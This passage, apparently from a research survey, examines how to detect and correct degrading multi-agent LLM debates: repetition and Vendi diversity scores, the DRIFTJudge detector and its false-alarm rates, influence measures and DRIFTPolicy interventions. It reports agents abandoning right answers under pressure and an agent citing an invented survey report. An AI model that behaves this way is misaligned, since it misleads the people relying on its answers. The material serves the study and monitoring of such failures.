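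A higher exponent β unexpectedly makes the last part smaller, because 1 − S is normally below 1. With S at 0.6, raising β from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the last part from 0.63 to 0.53. If two dialogues are otherwise the same, the one whose vocabulary grows faster therefore gets the lower score. The exponents also come from the dialogues themselves, so scores for different pairs of models aren't on quite the same scale.

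CORE still separates some obvious cases. An exchange in which both agents wrote "Same here" and talked vaguely about their week scored 0.002, while a conversation about making a spicy tuna roll scored 0.447.

Pandey and colleagues also say that CORE stayed stable over time. However, their plot runs across the 30 separate dialogues in each condition rather than the 10 turns within each dialogue, so it doesn't show whether a conversation gets worse as it goes on.

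Their self-play results complicate Hamilton's explanation. In casual talk, Mistral 7B scored 0.45 with instruction training and 0.09 without it, and Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 7B showed similar gains. Instruction training can therefore make a model's conversations more varied even if it makes the model worse at imitating different authors. Base models easily fall into verbatim loops, which probably explains part of the gain.

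Vocabulary growth is also a poor detector of semantic collapse, because agents can keep adding new words while their subject narrows, as Kong and colleagues' agents did.

### The Vendi score for three messages

The Vendi score does better with paraphrases, because it can use embeddings. Suppose three messages all have the same similarity c to one another. The eigenvalues of their similarity table, after dividing by three, are

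(1 + 2c)/3, (1 − c)/3 and (1 − c)/3

If c is 0.9, the eigenvalues are 0.933, 0.033 and 0.033. The score is then

V = exp(−0.933 ln 0.933 − 2 × 0.033 ln 0.033) ≈ exp(0.291) ≈ 1.34

The three messages contain about as much variety as 1.34 completely different ones. If c is 0.2, the eigenvalues are 0.467, 0.267 and 0.267, and the score rises to about 2.89.

The Vendi score can also show copying that the average pairwise similarity would miss. If two of three messages are identical and the third has a similarity of 0 to both, the average is one third and the Vendi score is 1.89. If all three pairs have a similarity of one third, the average is the same but the score is 2.70.

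A program can track a conversation by computing the score over the last ten messages and checking whether it falls. The number of messages has to stay fixed because the highest possible score equals that number. The order of the messages doesn't affect the score, so it can't show whether agents returned to an old idea or moved steadily towards a new one. The score also relies on embeddings, which can place contradictory messages close together.

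### A model as judge

All these methods measure variety, but a model acting as a judge can try to assess quality directly. Becker and colleagues built one called DRIFTJudge to detect problem drift without the answer key. After each round, it compares the group's new solution with the previous one and flags drift if the previous one seems better. The judge runs on the same model as the debaters.

On MMLU-Pro, the detector caught 57% of the rounds in which the group's answer got worse, and it raised no alarm in 92% of the others. But only 15% of its alarms were correct, because the answer rarely got worse. The published rates imply that this happened in about 24 of every 1,000 rounds.

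| Out of 1,000 comparisons | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer got worse | 14 | 10 | 24 |
| The answer did not get worse | 78 | 898 | 976 |

The judge's overall accuracy is 91%, but a judge that never raised an alarm would be right about 98% of the time and catch no falls. For half of its alarms to be correct, the judge would have to raise no alarm in about 98.6% of the rounds without a fall, while still catching as many falls as it does now.

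The judge also shares the debaters' knowledge, so an argument that misled them may mislead it too. Its prompt is a general one for comparing assistants' answers, and it lists creativity and level of detail alongside accuracy, though those two criteria don't help in deciding whether option B is correct.

### Tracking who changes whose mind

For questions without a right answer, Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, measured how agents influence one another. In every round, each agent states a position from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and another model scores the quality of its reasoning from 0 to 1. The researchers calculate four measures from these numbers:

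- engagement, the average size of an agent's changes of position, with well-reasoned changes counting more
- responsiveness, how often an agent moves closer to the average of the others
- influence asymmetry, how far the movement is towards one particular agent
- balance, whether the group converges gradually, without a sudden collapse or repeated reversals

For influence asymmetry, they count how often other agents move towards each agent's earlier position, again giving more weight to well-reasoned changes. If pₐ is agent a's share of this influence and there are A agents, the formula is

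asymmetry = 1 − (−Σ pₐ ln pₐ) / ln A

The result is 0 when three agents have equal influence, 1 when one agent has all of it, and about 0.21 when one agent has two thirds and the other two have a sixth each.

The formula for balance is

balance = (1 − Cₘₐₓ / Cₜₒₜₐₗ) × (1 − V / (T − 2))

Cₜₒₜₐₗ is how much the spread of positions shrinks over the whole debate, and Cₘₐₓ is the largest drop in a single round. V counts the switches between converging and diverging, and T is the number of rounds. If the spread falls evenly from 1.6 to 0 over five rounds, it drops by 0.4 from each round to the next and the balance is 0.75. If it falls to 0 in a single step, the balance is 0.

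A debate in which nobody changes position gets a perfect balance of 1, because the formula includes a tiny number added to Cₜₒₜₐₗ to avoid dividing by zero. But its engagement is 0, so a designer should read the two measures together. Balance also requires at least three rounds, and many debates have fewer.

Pitre and colleagues tested the measures by instructing agents to misbehave in particular ways. Engagement fell by 81% when agents refused to change position, and balance fell by 76% when they agreed too early. The measures therefore respond to these faults when agents commit them on purpose, but the same faults may be harder to detect in an ordinary debate.

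They then showed people pairs of debates on city planning or politics. The agents in the political debates played US senators such as Bernie Sanders and Tim Scott. The average of the four measures matched people's preference in 70–75% of comparisons, while a model judge did so in 56–63%. Whether the agents had reached consensus predicted people's preference little better than chance. But the researchers had asked people to consider engagement, responsiveness and fair influence, which are nearly the same qualities the measures capture. With 60 pairs per topic, each percentage is also uncertain by about 11 points either way.

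The measures were somewhat related to accuracy on 100 MMLU-Pro questions. When the majority was wrong at first, debates with high scores ended with the right answer 74% of the time, compared with 40% for those with low scores. Some of this difference follows from the definitions, because a group that starts with a wrong majority can recover only if agents change their answers, and changing answers raises engagement. Accuracy levelled off or fell when some of the scores became very high.

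High asymmetry isn't always a fault either. If one agent has found a proof, the others should follow it. Pitre and colleagues therefore gave agents different roles, such as skeptic and verifier, so that each had something to contribute.

### False alarms and misses

The table shows how three of the detectors would probably respond to five typical conversations of ten or more messages.

| What the agents do | Repeated word sequences | Similarity of consecutive messages | Vendi score with embeddings |
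|---|---|---|---|
| Send the same message repeatedly | alarm | alarm | alarm |
| Alternate between two very different messages | alarm | no alarm | alarm |
| Rephrase one point in new words | no alarm | alarm if it uses embeddings | alarm |
| Keep confirming a right answer | alarm | alarm | alarm |
| Argue themselves into a wrong answer in varied prose | no alarm | no alarm | no alarm |

The fourth row is common, and it is a false alarm if the purpose is to find wrong answers. In Becker and colleagues' multiple-choice debates, about 60% of groups were right in both the first and last rounds, and 27% were wrong in both. So a group that keeps the same answer for seven rounds is more likely to be repeating a right answer than a wrong one, at least on those tasks.

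The problem in the last row is more serious for debates, because the text looks normal while accuracy falls. Combining repetition detectors doesn't solve it, since none of them checks whether the reasoning is correct.

Repetition can also be harmless when a model has nothing to achieve. One view Kellogg considers is that the countdown loop was neither good nor bad, because the model had no goal.

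A detection is therefore mainly evidence about the messages. Suppose three agents agree in round two and repeat their answer for eight more rounds. Those 24 further statements of agreement add almost nothing to the evidence from round two, so they shouldn't make a reader more confident in the answer. They don't show that the answer is wrong either.

### What a system can do after an alarm

The response that uses the least computation is to stop and keep the current answer. This suits agents that have finished their work and are only exchanging thanks. A false alarm does little harm if the agents were not going to improve their answer. But if the discussion has already led them to replace a right answer with a wrong one, stopping keeps the wrong one.

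A system can also fall back on a vote over the agents' first independent answers. This takes almost no extra computation because the answers already exist, and Choi and colleagues found that such a vote often beats the debate that follows. The vote discards any real corrections the agents made during the debate, so it makes most sense when the later rounds contain no new calculation or evidence.

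Restoring the answer from the previous round is a smaller step back, and could be worthwhile even though DRIFTJudge makes many mistakes. In the 1,000 comparisons above, restoring the earlier answer after every alarm would undo 14 real falls. It would do no harm after most of the 78 false alarms, because both answers were right or both were wrong. Over whole debates on MMLU-Pro, improvements were about half as common as losses. If the same holds for single rounds, and the judge flags improvements as often as other harmless rounds, restoring answers would wrongly undo only about one improvement. Becker and colleagues didn't test this response.

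They did test two others. One discards the round's messages and has the agents write new ones. The other, DRIFTPolicy, adds a fourth agent that reads the discussion, checks it for a list of problems, such as circular discussion or excessive agreement, and gives the debaters brief advice for the next round.

DRIFTPolicy reduced the number of drifting debates by 31% with weaker agents. With Llama 3.1 70B, it reduced the average number from 49.0 to 39.7 out of 373 debates (19%). Regenerating the round reduced the number to 35.7 (27%). DRIFTPolicy's result varied considerably between runs.

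These counts show what the responses could achieve with a perfect detector, because the researchers used the answer key to decide when to intervene. This gives regeneration an advantage it would not have in practice. The agents got another try only after their answer had become worse, so even a random change could help, and the system never discarded an improvement.

The two responses still helped when DRIFTJudge replaced the answer key. Over seven rounds of debate with voting, Qwen2 7B's accuracy fell by 3.66 points without intervention and by only 0.08 with DRIFTPolicy. For Llama, regenerating rounds reduced the loss from 4.65 points to 2.59, while DRIFTPolicy was less effective. The judge and the adviser together added about 8.5% to the debate's computation. But in both cases the group ended slightly below its round-one accuracy, so stopping after that round would have done at least as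 well with much less computation.

The adviser may also do harm after a false alarm. Its prompt states that the discussion is going badly, which is untrue for most of DRIFTJudge's alarms. Hao and colleagues found that agents change their answers more often when someone tells them to reconsider, and some of the answers they abandon will have been right. Asking the adviser to decide first whether there is a problem might reduce this risk.

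None of these responses adds new facts. When agents disagree about something they can check, the system can get new information by running a test, searching for a document or asking a person. That information has to be relevant to the disagreement and stay in the agents' history, unlike the unrelated text that Kong and colleagues inserted.

Outside information is most useful when it can settle the question. In the debate about fights at school, a search for the invented survey report could have exposed the mistake before the group changed its answer, but a repetition detector would not have flagged it. When an agent introduces new evidence like this, checking the source right away is safer than waiting for signs of collapse.
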